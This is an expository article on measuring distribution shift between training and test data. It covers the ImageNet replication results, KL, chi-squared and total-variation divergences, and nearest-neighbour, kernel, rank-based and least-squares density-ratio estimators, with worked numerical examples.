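# Estimating how far a test distribution has shifted from the training data

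## What is a distribution shift, and how is its size defined?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. Let P be the probability distribution behind the training data and Q the one behind the test data. People usually check a model by splitting one dataset at random, fitting on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so this check cannot detect a Q that differs from P. Probability theory offers several measures of how far apart two distributions are. Most work on the size of a shift either estimates one of these measures from samples or decides how large a value to prepare for.

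### A test set that should have matched

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and was for years the standard benchmark for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They drew candidate images from Flickr, the original source, kept to a similar upload period, and paid crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given category. Every classifier they tested did worse on the resulting 10,000 images. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess matches the label, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

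Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, because sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point either way. If years of tuning against the old test set had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Instead, each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, although Recht and colleagues concede that this check would not detect a penalty that hit all models equally. Their leading explanation was therefore a "distribution gap", a systematic difference between the old and new images.

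Accuracy depended heavily on how the final images were picked. Each image has a selection frequency, the share of workers who judged that it showed its category. The main test set matched the original test set's selection frequencies. Of two other sets drawn from the same candidate pool, the second took only images with a frequency above 0.7, and the third took only the ten most often selected images in each category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third.

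*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced a flaw in the matching to noise. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were imprecise. The Flickr pool held many poor images, while ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr image. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. Those coins look the same as coins rigged to land heads until someone tosses them again. With forty workers per image, the average frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new. After correction for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

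Later work suggests that the labels explain part of the drop in accuracy. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, report that about 48 per cent of the new images have more than one valid label, against about 16 per cent of the old. Across 315 models, top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 14 points under ordinary scoring, but by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. However, the lists of valid labels for the two sets came from separate annotation efforts, and a more generous list for the new images would by itself reduce the drop. An earlier count that Anzaku and colleagues cite, on 1,000 images from each set, found a much smaller difference in the share of images with multiple labels, 34.4 against 30.0 per cent.

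P and Q still differ after both corrections, but the explanation changes from a general failure of the models to a surplus of images that people find hard to recognise or that show several things at once. The case also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the shift, so the size of the shift has to be defined from P and Q themselves. By the original measurements, the set of most-selected images was the furthest from ImageNet in selection frequency, yet accuracy on it went up.

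### What can change

Each example is an input X with a label Y, so P and Q are distributions over pairs (X, Y). Three kinds of change between P and Q have names.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes while the distribution of the labels Y given X stays the same. For example, a clinic that trained a model on young patients starts to see older ones, but a patient with a given record has the same risk as before. In a label shift, the distribution of Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays the same, as when influenza becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. In a concept shift, the distribution of Y given X changes, as when annotators adopt a new rule for what counts as a "throne".

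The appropriate correction depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, one can reweight the training examples, and under label shift, one can correct the model's predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023, *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*). Much of the literature assumes covariate shift, partly because it is convenient. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, agree with the objection that covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially where unobserved factors influence both X and Y.

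The three kinds of shift also overlap. Suppose that 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have influenza at training time and 30 per cent at test time, and that in both periods 80 per cent of patients with influenza have a fever, as do 10 per cent of those without. This is a pure label shift, because the distribution of X given Y stays fixed. But the probability that a feverish patient has influenza rises from 47 to 77 per cent, so Y given X changes too. The share of patients with fever also rises, from 17 to 31 per cent, so the distribution of X changes as well. Calling a shift a "label shift" therefore doesn't specify how much these other distributions change.

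### The density ratio and the f-divergences

Nearly every measure in this field starts from the density ratio, r(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. A value of 3 means the point is three times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution. If P and Q are equal, r is 1 everywhere. The same definition works for pairs (x, y).

An f-divergence condenses the departures of r from 1 into one number:

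D_f(Q||P) = the average under P of f(r),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Since r always averages to 1 under P, convexity guarantees that the result is never negative. Three choices of f recur.

- The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence has f(r) = r log r. It equals the average of log r under Q, in nats if the logarithm is natural, and can be read as the average evidence that one test point gives for having come from Q rather than P.
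- The chi-squared divergence has f(r) = (r − 1)². It is the variance of r under P, and hence the variance of the weights that anyone would use to make training data imitate test data. Cauchois and colleagues define it with a factor of one half, so their values must be doubled before a comparison.
- Total variation has f(r) = ½|r − 1|. It equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event, and lies between 0 and 1. Someone who sees a single point, drawn from P or Q with equal odds, can guess its origin correctly with probability (1 + total variation)/2 at best.

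Swapping P and Q leaves total variation unchanged but can change KL and chi-squared. If P is half adults and half children and Q is all adults, then r is 2 for adults and 0 for children, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a total variation of 0.5. If instead the model learned from adults only and half the test data are children, total variation is still 0.5, but KL and chi-squared are infinite. They would be infinite even if children made up only 1 per cent of the test data, although total variation would then be 0.01.

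The reason is how fast f grows. Where Q has mass and P has none, r is infinite, and the contribution of that region depends on the limit of f(r)/r as r grows. This limit is infinite for KL and chi-squared, and one half for total variation. The infinite value reflects a practical limit, since no reweighting of data on adults will produce data on a child. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that Q puts no mass where P has none, and they measure from Q to P so that the regions where test data fall count most. Cauchois and colleagues allow only functions f for which the limit is infinite, so a guarantee for every Q within a finite divergence of P excludes any Q that contains a kind of case absent from P, however rare.

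### One shift, three sizes

Let P be the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be the normal distribution with mean m > 0 and variance 1. The density ratio of Q to P is r(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and a short calculation then gives the divergences.

KL is the average of log r = mx − m²/2 under Q. Since x has mean m under Q, this equals m²/2. Chi-squared is the average of r² under P, minus 1, which equals exp(m²) − 1. Total variation is the difference between the probabilities of the event on which P and Q disagree most. This event is the set where r exceeds 1, which is everything to the right of m/2. It has probability Φ(m/2) under Q and 1 − Φ(m/2) under P, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so the total variation is 2Φ(m/2) − 1.

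| m | KL | chi-squared | total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 4.5 | about 8,100 | 0.866 |

For the smallest shift, chi-squared is about twice KL, which is typical of small shifts. Between m = 1 and m = 3, KL grows ninefold and total variation a little more than doubles, since it cannot exceed 1, while chi-squared grows by a factor of about 4,700. Nearly all of the chi-squared value of 8,100 at m = 3 comes from values of x around 6, where r is enormous. P produces a value above 6 about once in a billion draws, so a training sample of ordinary size contains nothing from the region that determines chi-squared.

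Different divergences can rank the same two shifts differently. Compare the case m = 1 with a Q that equals P except that one rare kind of input, with probability one in a million under P, now makes up 1 per cent of the data. For this second shift, KL is 0.082 and total variation is 0.01, both far below the values for m = 1, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100, against 1.72 for m = 1. The size of a shift therefore depends on the divergence chosen, and the right choice depends on the use. The rare input matters for reweighting the training data but hardly matters for estimating how many cases are affected. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, similarly found that when they used divergences to test whether two samples differ, no single test was best throughout, and different f-divergences detected different local differences.

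Other distances do not use the density ratio. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. In the normal example it is m. It stays finite when P and Q do not overlap, but it depends on how distance between inputs is measured, so a change of units changes its value, whereas an f-divergence stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of a large family of features under P and Q. It suits smooth, broad differences, as Ribero and colleagues note, but can miss small local ones, and its power to detect a difference depends heavily on the kernel, the function that determines the features. Both distances are useful for deciding whether anything has changed, but they are harder to turn into statements about reweighting or about the worst case within a given divergence.

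### Two facts about divergences

The first fact, the data-processing inequality, is that applying the same operation, fixed or random, to draws from P and Q cannot increase any f-divergence between them. Discarding information about the draws therefore cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart. In the normal example with m = 1, suppose we record only whether each x exceeds 0.5. KL falls from 0.5 to 0.31 and chi-squared from 1.72 to 0.69. Total variation stays at 0.383 because, in this example, it depends only on the probability that x exceeds 0.5 under each distribution, which the record preserves.

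The inequality allows Cauchois and colleagues to replace each whole image with a single nonconformity score, which is large when a label fits the model's prediction badly. If Q is within some divergence of P, the scores under Q are within the same divergence of the scores under P, so protecting against shifts of that size in the scores also protects against them in the data. But two distributions of scores can be identical even when the inputs behind them have nothing in common, so the divergence between summaries of the data, such as these scores, is only a lower bound on the divergence between the data.

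The second fact is special to KL, which splits exactly into a part for one variable and a part for the other given the first:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

Here KL(X) compares the distributions of the inputs alone. KL(Y|X) compares the distributions of the label at each input and averages the result over the inputs in Q. KL(Y) and KL(X|Y) are defined the same way with X and Y swapped. Covariate shift means KL(Y|X) = 0, and label shift means KL(X|Y) = 0.

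In the influenza example, the total shift is 0.154 nats. If we split it by label first, KL(Y) is 0.154 and KL(X|Y) is zero, as a label shift requires. If we split it by input first, KL(X) is 0.059 and KL(Y|X) is 0.095. An analyst who recorded only who had a fever would measure KL(X), which is a little over a third of the shift. Maia Polo and colleagues use the identity to get terms that are hard to estimate directly, such as KL(Y|X), which they calculate by subtracting their estimate of KL(X) from their estimate of KL(X,Y).

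### A past shift and a future one

"Estimating the shift" can mean two different tasks. One is to measure a shift that has already happened, using samples from both P and Q. D_f(Q||P) then has a true value, so an estimate can be more or less accurate. The other is to decide how large a shift to prepare for before any test data exist. This means choosing a radius ρ, the largest divergence from P against which a robust method will protect. The only evidence for this choice is validation data, which are labelled examples from P that were not used to fit the model. There is no true value to recover from these data, because they were not drawn from the future Q.

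Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius ρ using variation within the validation data. They argue that future data may well differ from present data by as much as parts of the present data differ from one another. They look for regions of the validation data where the model does badly and make ρ large enough to cover them. They then use ρ in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate. They call their way of choosing plausible shifts "well-motivated, but still heuristic", which is fair because it can fail if the future brings a change unlike any variation in the validation data.

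"Classification" and "regression" refer to different procedures for past and future shifts. For a past shift, classification means training a classifier to tell test points from training points and computing r from its predicted probabilities, while regression means fitting r itself as a function of the input. For a future shift, there are no test points yet, so regression means predicting the nonconformity score from the inputs to find the direction in which the model gets worse. Classification would mean separating the validation examples with high scores from those with low ones.

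What we can estimate also depends on the data we have from Q. Without test data, we can only choose a radius. With unlabelled test data, we can estimate KL(X), which by the chain rule is a lower bound on the whole shift, but we cannot detect a change in Y given X without further assumptions.

A few test labels make it possible to estimate the other terms, but they are hardly enough to train a classifier on pairs (x, y) when x is an image. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a classifier on X alone, using the plentiful unlabelled data, and then replacing X with the classifier's output, a single number, when the labels are added. By the data-processing inequality, this replacement cannot increase the divergence. If the first classifier is ideal, KL(X) is unchanged, so any reduction comes from the term for the change in Y given X.

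With many test labels, we can estimate every term of the chain rule. We can also measure the model's accuracy on Q directly or train a new model on the test data, so a divergence is mainly useful for showing which part of the distribution shifted.

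## How do nearest-neighbour and other nonparametric estimators work?

A nonparametric estimator assumes only general properties of P and Q, usually that their densities are smooth. It does not assume that they belong to a family with a known formula, such as the normal distributions. Suppose we have n test points from Q and m training points from P, each a list of d numbers. If the points are inputs without labels, the result estimates KL(X), the shift in the inputs alone.

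### Counting points in bins

The simplest approach is the plug-in method, which estimates both distributions and puts the estimates into the formula for the divergence. One way is to divide the input space into bins and count the points in each. The share of test points in each bin estimates the test distribution Q, the share of training points estimates the training distribution P, and the sum of (test share) × log(test share / training share) over all bins estimates the KL divergence.

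Wide bins lower the divergence because they hide the differences inside them. Narrow bins preserve more of those differences but contain few points, so the share of points in each bin becomes unreliable. If a bin holds a test point but no training point, the estimate of KL divergence is infinite. Bu, Zou and colleagues point out in *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) that this can happen at any sample size, so the plug-in estimate has infinite bias. They avoid the problem by adding a constant, such as 1, to every training count.

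Bins that are rare in the training data remain a problem. Suppose Q splits evenly between two categories, and P gives one of them a probability of 1 in 20,000. KL is then 4.3 nats. If P gives that category a probability of e^(−10,000) instead, KL is about 5,000 nats. In both cases, a sample of 1,000 training points will most likely contain no example of the category, so the data cannot distinguish the two cases. Bu and colleagues use an argument of this kind to prove that no estimator is reliable for all pairs of discrete distributions, so they assume that the density ratio r never exceeds some bound R.

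Under this assumption, the add-a-constant estimate converges to the true value only if the number of test points grows faster than B and the number of training points grows faster than B × R. With 1,000 bins and R = 50, it needs well over 1,000 test points and well over 50,000 training points. Bu and colleagues also construct an estimator that uses a polynomial instead of the logarithm for bins with few points. This reduces both requirements by a factor of log B, about 7 in this example. Apart from constant factors, no estimator can do better in the worst case if R is at least (log B)², here about 48.

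In several dimensions, the number of bins becomes the main obstacle. Ten intervals per coordinate make 10^d bins, or 100 for d = 2 and 10^20 for d = 20. Even two intervals per coordinate make 1,048,576 bins for d = 20, and such wide bins would hide most differences. Adapting the bins to the data, so that they are narrower where points are dense, leaves fewer bins in empty regions, but Ribero and colleagues note that methods of this type still tend to do badly in high dimensions.

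Kernel density estimation, which averages over a window around each point instead of using fixed bins, has the same problem. If the data fill a unit cube evenly, a window a tenth as wide as the cube contains one point in 100 for d = 2 and one point in 10^20 for d = 20.

### From densities to distances

The k-nearest-neighbour estimator widens the window until it contains k points. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) derives it as follows.

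KL is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under Q, so the average of this quantity over the n test points approximates it. That leaves the two densities at each test point x. To estimate q(x), draw a ball around x and enlarge it until it contains k other test points. Call its radius ε. The ball contains a share k/(n − 1) of the other test points, and this share approximates the probability that Q gives to the ball. If the density hardly varies inside the ball, that probability is also close to q(x) times the ball's volume, which is c·ε^d for a constant c that depends only on d. Setting the two equal gives

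q̂(x) = k / ((n − 1) · c · ε^d).

Now enlarge a ball around the same x until it contains k training points, and call its radius ν. The same reasoning gives

p̂(x) = k / (m · c · ν^d).

Dividing q̂ by p̂ cancels both k and c, and only the distances and the sample sizes remain:

r̂(x) = (m / (n − 1)) · (ν/ε)^d.

Taking logarithms and averaging over the test points gives the estimator,

KL ≈ (d/n) · Σ log(νᵢ/εᵢ) + log(m/(n − 1)).

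The estimate is large when test points lie close to one another and far from the training points. The last term adjusts for the sample sizes, because distances to the larger sample are shorter even when P and Q are equal.

In a small example with d = 1 and k = 1, the training points are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the test points are 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Then m/(n − 1) = 4/2 = 2.

| Test point | Nearest other test point (ε) | Nearest training point (ν) | ν/ε | Estimated r |
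|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The logarithms of the last column are 1.39, 1.79 and 0. The estimate is their average, 1.06 nats. It is very unstable with so few points. Moving the training point at 5 to 4 lowers it to 0.69. An estimate can also be negative, although KL cannot. Exact duplicates in the data break the formula because a distance of zero has no logarithm.

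The KL estimate can keep k at 1 or 3 however large the samples become. With k fixed, q̂(x) does not converge to q(x), because the probability inside the ball keeps fluctuating around k/n. These fluctuations also raise the average of log q̂ by log k − ψ(k), where ψ is the digamma function. The shift is 0.58 for k = 1 and 0.18 for k = 3. Jiao, Gao and Han (2017), in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal*, study the related estimator of entropy, the average of −log q, which must correct for this shift. In the KL estimate, log q̂ and log p̂ are both too high by the same amount on average, so the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Averaging over many test points reduces the remaining noise.

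### Where the nearest-neighbour estimate is biased

q̂ estimates the average density over each ball. This equals the density at the centre if the density is constant inside the ball, as the derivation assumed, but differs from it where the density curves. For smooth densities the difference shrinks with the square of the radius, so it matters little if the balls are small.

Boundaries cause a larger error. Let Q be uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and P uniform on the interval from 0 to 2. For a test point at 0.5, half of the ball around it lies where Q has no mass, so q̂ is half the true density. The training ball around the same point is unaffected, because P extends on both sides. The estimated log ratio at that point is therefore too low by log 2, or 0.69. Larger samples shrink the balls, so fewer test points are close enough to the boundary to be affected, but the error at the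 boundary itself does not shrink.

In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away, so the balls that contain them are large. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, a cube-shaped neighbourhood containing three of them has sides 0.055 long when d = 2 and 0.75 long when d = 20. In 20 dimensions, nearly every neighbourhood therefore extends past the cube's boundary.

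Densities without boundaries, such as the normal, have tails where the points are sparse. The balls there are wide, so the density can change several-fold from one side of a ball to the other.

A different error arises when the data occupy fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. If points with 20 coordinates lie on a flat five-dimensional surface, the probability inside a small ball grows with the fifth power of its radius, so the correct multiplier in the formula is 5. Using d = 20 instead makes the distance term four times too large.

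### How many points are enough?

Zhao and Lai calculate how fast the bias shrinks as the samples grow, and they do so under two sets of assumptions.

In the bounded case, both densities have bounded support and stay between two positive constants on it. The support of Q lies inside that of P, and its boundary has limited area and no very sharp corners. Boundaries then dominate the bias, which shrinks like N^(−1/d) up to logarithmic factors, where N is the smaller sample size.

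In the smooth case, the densities have bounded second derivatives everywhere and may approach zero. The bias then shrinks like N^(−2γ/(d+2)), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the tails. This number is 1 for the normal distribution and ½ for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. In their work on entropy, Jiao and colleagues reached the same exponent as for γ = 1. They made no assumption about how close the density comes to zero, but they assumed that the data lie on a domain without boundaries.

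The following table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the bias.

| Assumptions | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded support | 4 times | about 1 million times |
| Smooth, γ = 1 | 4 times | about 2,000 times |
| Smooth, γ = ½ | 16 times | about 4 million times |

If the constants in these rates were 1, reducing the bias to 0.1 nats would take 100 points for d = 2. For d = 20, it would take 10^11 points in the smooth case with γ = 1 and 10^20 in the bounded case. The constants are unknown in practice, so these figures are not sample-size recommendations, but no plausible constant would offset such a large difference.

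Zhao and Lai also derive lower bounds on the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee over a class of distributions. In both cases the bounds nearly match the nearest-neighbour rates, so a better algorithm could not improve the worst-case rate much under the same assumptions. An estimator given the exact supports could correct for the boundaries and converge faster in the bounded case.

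The bounds on the total error also require r to stay below some constant, because otherwise some regions may have many test points and hardly any training points. The bounds therefore don't cover one of the most familiar examples of a shift, two normal distributions with different means, because r grows without limit in one direction.

Zhao and Lai's simulations suggest that the variance shrinks only somewhat more slowly when r is unbounded. With k = 3 and equal sample sizes, they measured the exponent of the variance's decay with sample size, which should be 1 under their theory when r is bounded. For normal distributions with different means, it was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.81 in one, two and three dimensions. With equal means and different variances, where r is bounded, it was 0.99 or higher.

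For two uniform distributions, the bias shrank at close to the predicted rate, with exponents of 1.01, 0.51 and 0.34 in one, two and three dimensions against predictions of 1, 0.50 and 0.33. For normal distributions with different variances, it shrank faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.68 instead of 0.50 in two dimensions. The worst-case rates can therefore be pessimistic for a particular pair of distributions. The simulations stop at three dimensions, so they don't show how much better than the worst case an estimate would be in 20 dimensions.

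### Correcting a plug-in estimate

Another way to improve the rate is to accept imperfect density estimates and remove the largest part of the error they cause. This method uses a von Mises expansion, a Taylor expansion for quantities that depend on whole distributions.

Split the data in half and use one half to compute density estimates q̂ and p̂, with ratio r̂ = q̂/p̂. The plug-in value is the KL divergence between q̂ and p̂. To see how it changes as q̂ and p̂ move towards the true q and p, consider small changes at a single point x. Adding a little mass to q̂ at x changes the divergence at a rate of log r̂(x) + 1, and adding mass to p̂ at x changes it at a rate of −r̂(x). Multiplying these rates by q − q̂ and p − p̂, summing over all x and adding the result to the plug-in value gives

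KL ≈ (average of log r̂ under Q) − (average of r̂ under P) + 1.

The unknown densities now appear only through averages under Q and P, and the other half of the data can supply those.

Suppose r̂ is 10 per cent too high everywhere. The average of log r̂ alone would overestimate KL by log 1.1, or 0.095. The average of r̂ under P is 1.1 instead of 1, so the last two terms subtract 0.1, and the corrected value is only 0.005 too low. Apart from sampling noise, the corrected value is always too low, by about half the average squared relative error of r̂.

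If the two samples are of similar size, the averages have a sampling error of order 1/√n. The whole estimate achieves this rate if the relative error of r̂ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), because the square of that error is then no larger than the sampling error. With 10,000 points, this means a relative error of about 10 per cent.

Density estimates can be this accurate only if the densities are smooth enough. If a density has s bounded derivatives, the error of the best estimates shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is fast enough only if s is at least d/2. The density therefore needs one bounded derivative when d = 2 and ten when d = 20. The densities must also stay away from zero, because otherwise the relative errors in the tails can be huge.

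Further correction terms can reduce the requirement. Jiao and colleagues give the best possible error for entropy as n^(−4s/(4s+d)) + n^(−1/2) when the density stays away from zero. This reaches the 1/√n rate once s is at least d/4, or five derivatives for d = 20. The nearest-neighbour estimator cannot benefit from so much smoothness because it weights all points in the ball equally, and a method with only positive weights can exploit at most two derivatives.

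### Kernel estimates for any f-divergence

The same correction works for every differentiable f. Instead of averaging log r̂ and r̂, one averages f′(r̂) over the test points and r̂·f′(r̂) − f(r̂) over the training points, then subtracts the second average from the first. Ribero and colleagues use the same formula but derive it differently, as the maximum of an optimisation problem that defines the divergence.

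They estimate r with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The estimate r̂ is 1 plus a weighted sum of similarities between x and the sample points. The weights come from a closed formula rather than iterative training. The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row for each point in one of the samples, so the computation time grows with the cube of that sample's size. A regularisation parameter λ controls how far r̂ can depart from 1. A large λ makes the estimate stable but biases it towards 1, which means no shift.

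For divergences with a smooth f, such as KL and chi-squared, Ribero and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if r stays between two positive constants and the difference between P and Q is smooth relative to the kernel. The error from estimating r shrinks at best like N^(−1/6), where N is the smaller of the two sample sizes used to fit r̂. Even at that rate, halving this error takes 64 times as many points. The exponent does not depend on the dimension d, but the smoothness assumption becomes stricter as d grows, so the result does not contradict Zhao and Lai's lower bounds.

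The experiments measure how often a test detects that P and Q differ, not how close the estimated divergence is to the true one. In one benchmark from particle physics, P is an exponential distribution and Q adds a small bump to it. With 1,000 points from each distribution, the test detected the bump far more often using the corrected formula than using a direct average of f(r̂) under P. The best λ was about 1 for a small bump and 0.001 for a large one. Setting λ = 1 may work well for detecting a small shift but still greatly underestimate its size.

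A further comparison used 100 trials with 5,000 points from each distribution. When the bump was very narrow and made up about 0.35 per cent of Q, a test based on a regularised KL divergence detected it in 33 per cent of trials, one based on a regularised chi-squared divergence in 22 per cent, and maximum mean discrepancy in 3 per cent. The difference between the KL and chi-squared tests could be chance. When the bump was wider and made up about 4 per cent of Q, maximum mean discrepancy detected it in 62 per cent of trials, the KL test in 32 per cent, and the chi-squared test in 11 per cent.

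### Ranks instead of densities

*Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (Stein and de Frutos, 2026) uses ranks to estimate an f-divergence without estimating the density ratio. For one-dimensional data, the estimator draws one test point and K training points, and counts how many of the training points are no larger than the test point. This count, the rank, is a whole number from 0 to K. If the test and training distributions are equal, all K + 1 ranks are equally likely. The estimator repeats the comparison over the samples, makes a histogram of the ranks and calculates the f-divergence between the histogram and the uniform distribution.

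Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and variance 1. With K = 1, the estimate depends only on whether a test point exceeds a training point, which happens with probability 0.76. The KL divergence between (0.76, 0.24) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.14, well below the true value of 0.5.

If computed from the exact distributions instead of samples, the result never exceeds the true divergence. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because ranking a point against randomly drawn training points is a random operation on that point. Raising K never makes the result less accurate, because randomly deleting one of K + 1 training points turns a rank among K + 1 into a rank among K. The gap between the result and the true divergence shrinks no faster than 1/K.

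The guarantee no longer holds strictly when the divergence is estimated from samples. Random unevenness in the histogram looks like a divergence, and a larger K leaves fewer points for each rank. In the experiments, which used 10,000 points from each distribution, some averages over ten runs were slightly above the true value. The table gives the average estimate as a share of the true divergence.

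| Pair of distributions | Divergence | K = 32 | K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, means one unit apart | KL | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Normals, means two units apart | KL | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Laplace test data, normal training data | KL | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Laplace test data, normal training data | total variation | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so a large part of the KL divergence comes from extreme test points where there are almost no training points. All such points receive the highest or lowest rank, however far out they lie. Total variation depends little on these points, and the same histogram estimates it well. If the test data may have heavier tails than the training data, a low KL estimate from ranks is weak evidence that the shift is small.

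In higher dimensions, Stein and de Frutos project the data onto random directions, estimate the divergence along each one and average the results. The average is again a lower bound, but it can be very low because most directions capture little of the difference. They therefore multiply it by the number of dimensions, d, after which it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. This scaling is exact for KL when two normal distributions differ only in their means, because the squared length of the shift along a random direction averages 1/d of the total. In that case, the estimates were 0.90 to 1.17 times the true value for a shift of one unit in up to 50 dimensions. The scaling has no such justification in other cases. For a heavy-tailed Student t distribution against a normal one, the scaled KL estimates were only 0.16 to 0.32 times the true value. For a mixture of two normals against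 a single normal, the estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, reached 2.25 times the true value in 50 dimensions.

Stein and de Frutos also compared a rank-based estimator of KL with a neural-network estimator in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, using 10,000 to 5.12 million points from each distribution. The rank estimates were closer to the true value, especially with smaller samples. However, the coordinates in this test were independent, and the rank estimator relied on this by adding up one-dimensional divergences, while the network had to learn the whole distribution. On real data, such a sum will miss a shift entirely if only the correlations between coordinates change, because each coordinate keeps its own distribution and every term is zero.

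## How can a regression estimate the shift?

A regression fits the density ratio r directly as a function of the input, whereas most of the estimators described so far start from the two densities or from distances used in their place. Fitting r directly avoids dividing one estimated density by another, which magnifies errors, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out. For example, underestimating p by only 0.005 at a point where it is 0.010 doubles the ratio.

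The ratio can also be much simpler than the densities. If Q equals P, then r is 1 everywhere, however irregular p is. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) describes a class of pairs of distributions for which an estimator can recover r at a known rate, although no estimator can reliably recover p or q. For any sample size, a bump in p can be too narrow to detect, but it cancels in the ratio if q has the same bump.

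### Least squares without observed ratios

An ordinary regression compares its predictions with observed responses. Here there are none, because nobody observes r(x) at any point. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, found a way around this. Write E_P and E_Q for averages under P and Q, and let s be a candidate for r. Half the average squared error of s under P is

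½E_P[(s − r)²] = ½E_P[s²] − E_P[s·r] + ½E_P[r²].

Weighting P by r turns it into Q, so the middle term E_P[s·r] equals E_Q[s]. The last term does not depend on s. Minimising the squared error therefore amounts to minimising

J(s) = ½E_P[s²] − E_Q[s],

which no longer contains r. The training points supply the first average and the test points the second.

The usual choice for s is a weighted sum of b fixed functions, s(x) = α₁φ₁(x) + … + α_bφ_b(x). These functions are often Gaussian bumps with different centres and a common width. Let H be the b × b matrix whose entry (i, j) is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the training points, and let h be the vector whose entry i is the average of φᵢ over the test points. On the samples, J becomes ½αᵀHα − hᵀα. Adding a penalty ½λαᵀα, which discourages large weights, and setting the derivative to zero gives (H + λI)α = h, where I is the identity matrix. The solution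 is

α = (H + λI)⁻¹h.

This method is called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), where "importance" means the density ratio. An earlier version, LSIF, required all weights to be non-negative, so it needed a quadratic-programming solver or a stepwise algorithm in which numerical errors can build up. uLSIF solves one system of linear equations instead, but its estimate of r can be negative. Negative weights are commonly set to zero, as *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) does in work on Japanese labour statistics.

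The user still has to choose λ and the width of the bumps. Kanamori and colleagues compare settings by calculating J on held-out points from both samples, because on the points used for fitting, J looks best for whichever setting fits those points most closely. For uLSIF, the leave-one-out version of this check also has a closed formula, as *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) notes, so trying many settings takes little computation. In the original experiments, uLSIF was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) still calls it one of the most standard methods.

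### From the ratio to the chi-squared divergence

Because r averages to 1 under P, the chi-squared divergence E_P[(r − 1)²] equals E_P[r²] − 1. Weighting P by r gives Q, so E_P[r²] = E_Q[r], and one can estimate the divergence by averaging the fitted ratio over the test points and subtracting 1. *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026) uses uLSIF this way to compare normal samples with target samples. It calls the result the Pearson divergence, a name that often refers to half of chi-squared.

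The nearest-neighbour example has training points 0, 1, 2 and 5 and test points 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Suppose the two functions are φ₁(x) = 1 and φ₂(x) = x. Over the training points, x averages 2 and x² averages 7.5, so H has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 7.5). Over the test points, x averages 3.67, so h = (1, 3.67). With λ = 0, the solution is α = (0.048, 0.476), so the fitted ratio is 0.048 + 0.476x. It equals 1.48, 1.71 and 2.19 at the three test points. These values average 1.79, and subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared estimate of 0.79.

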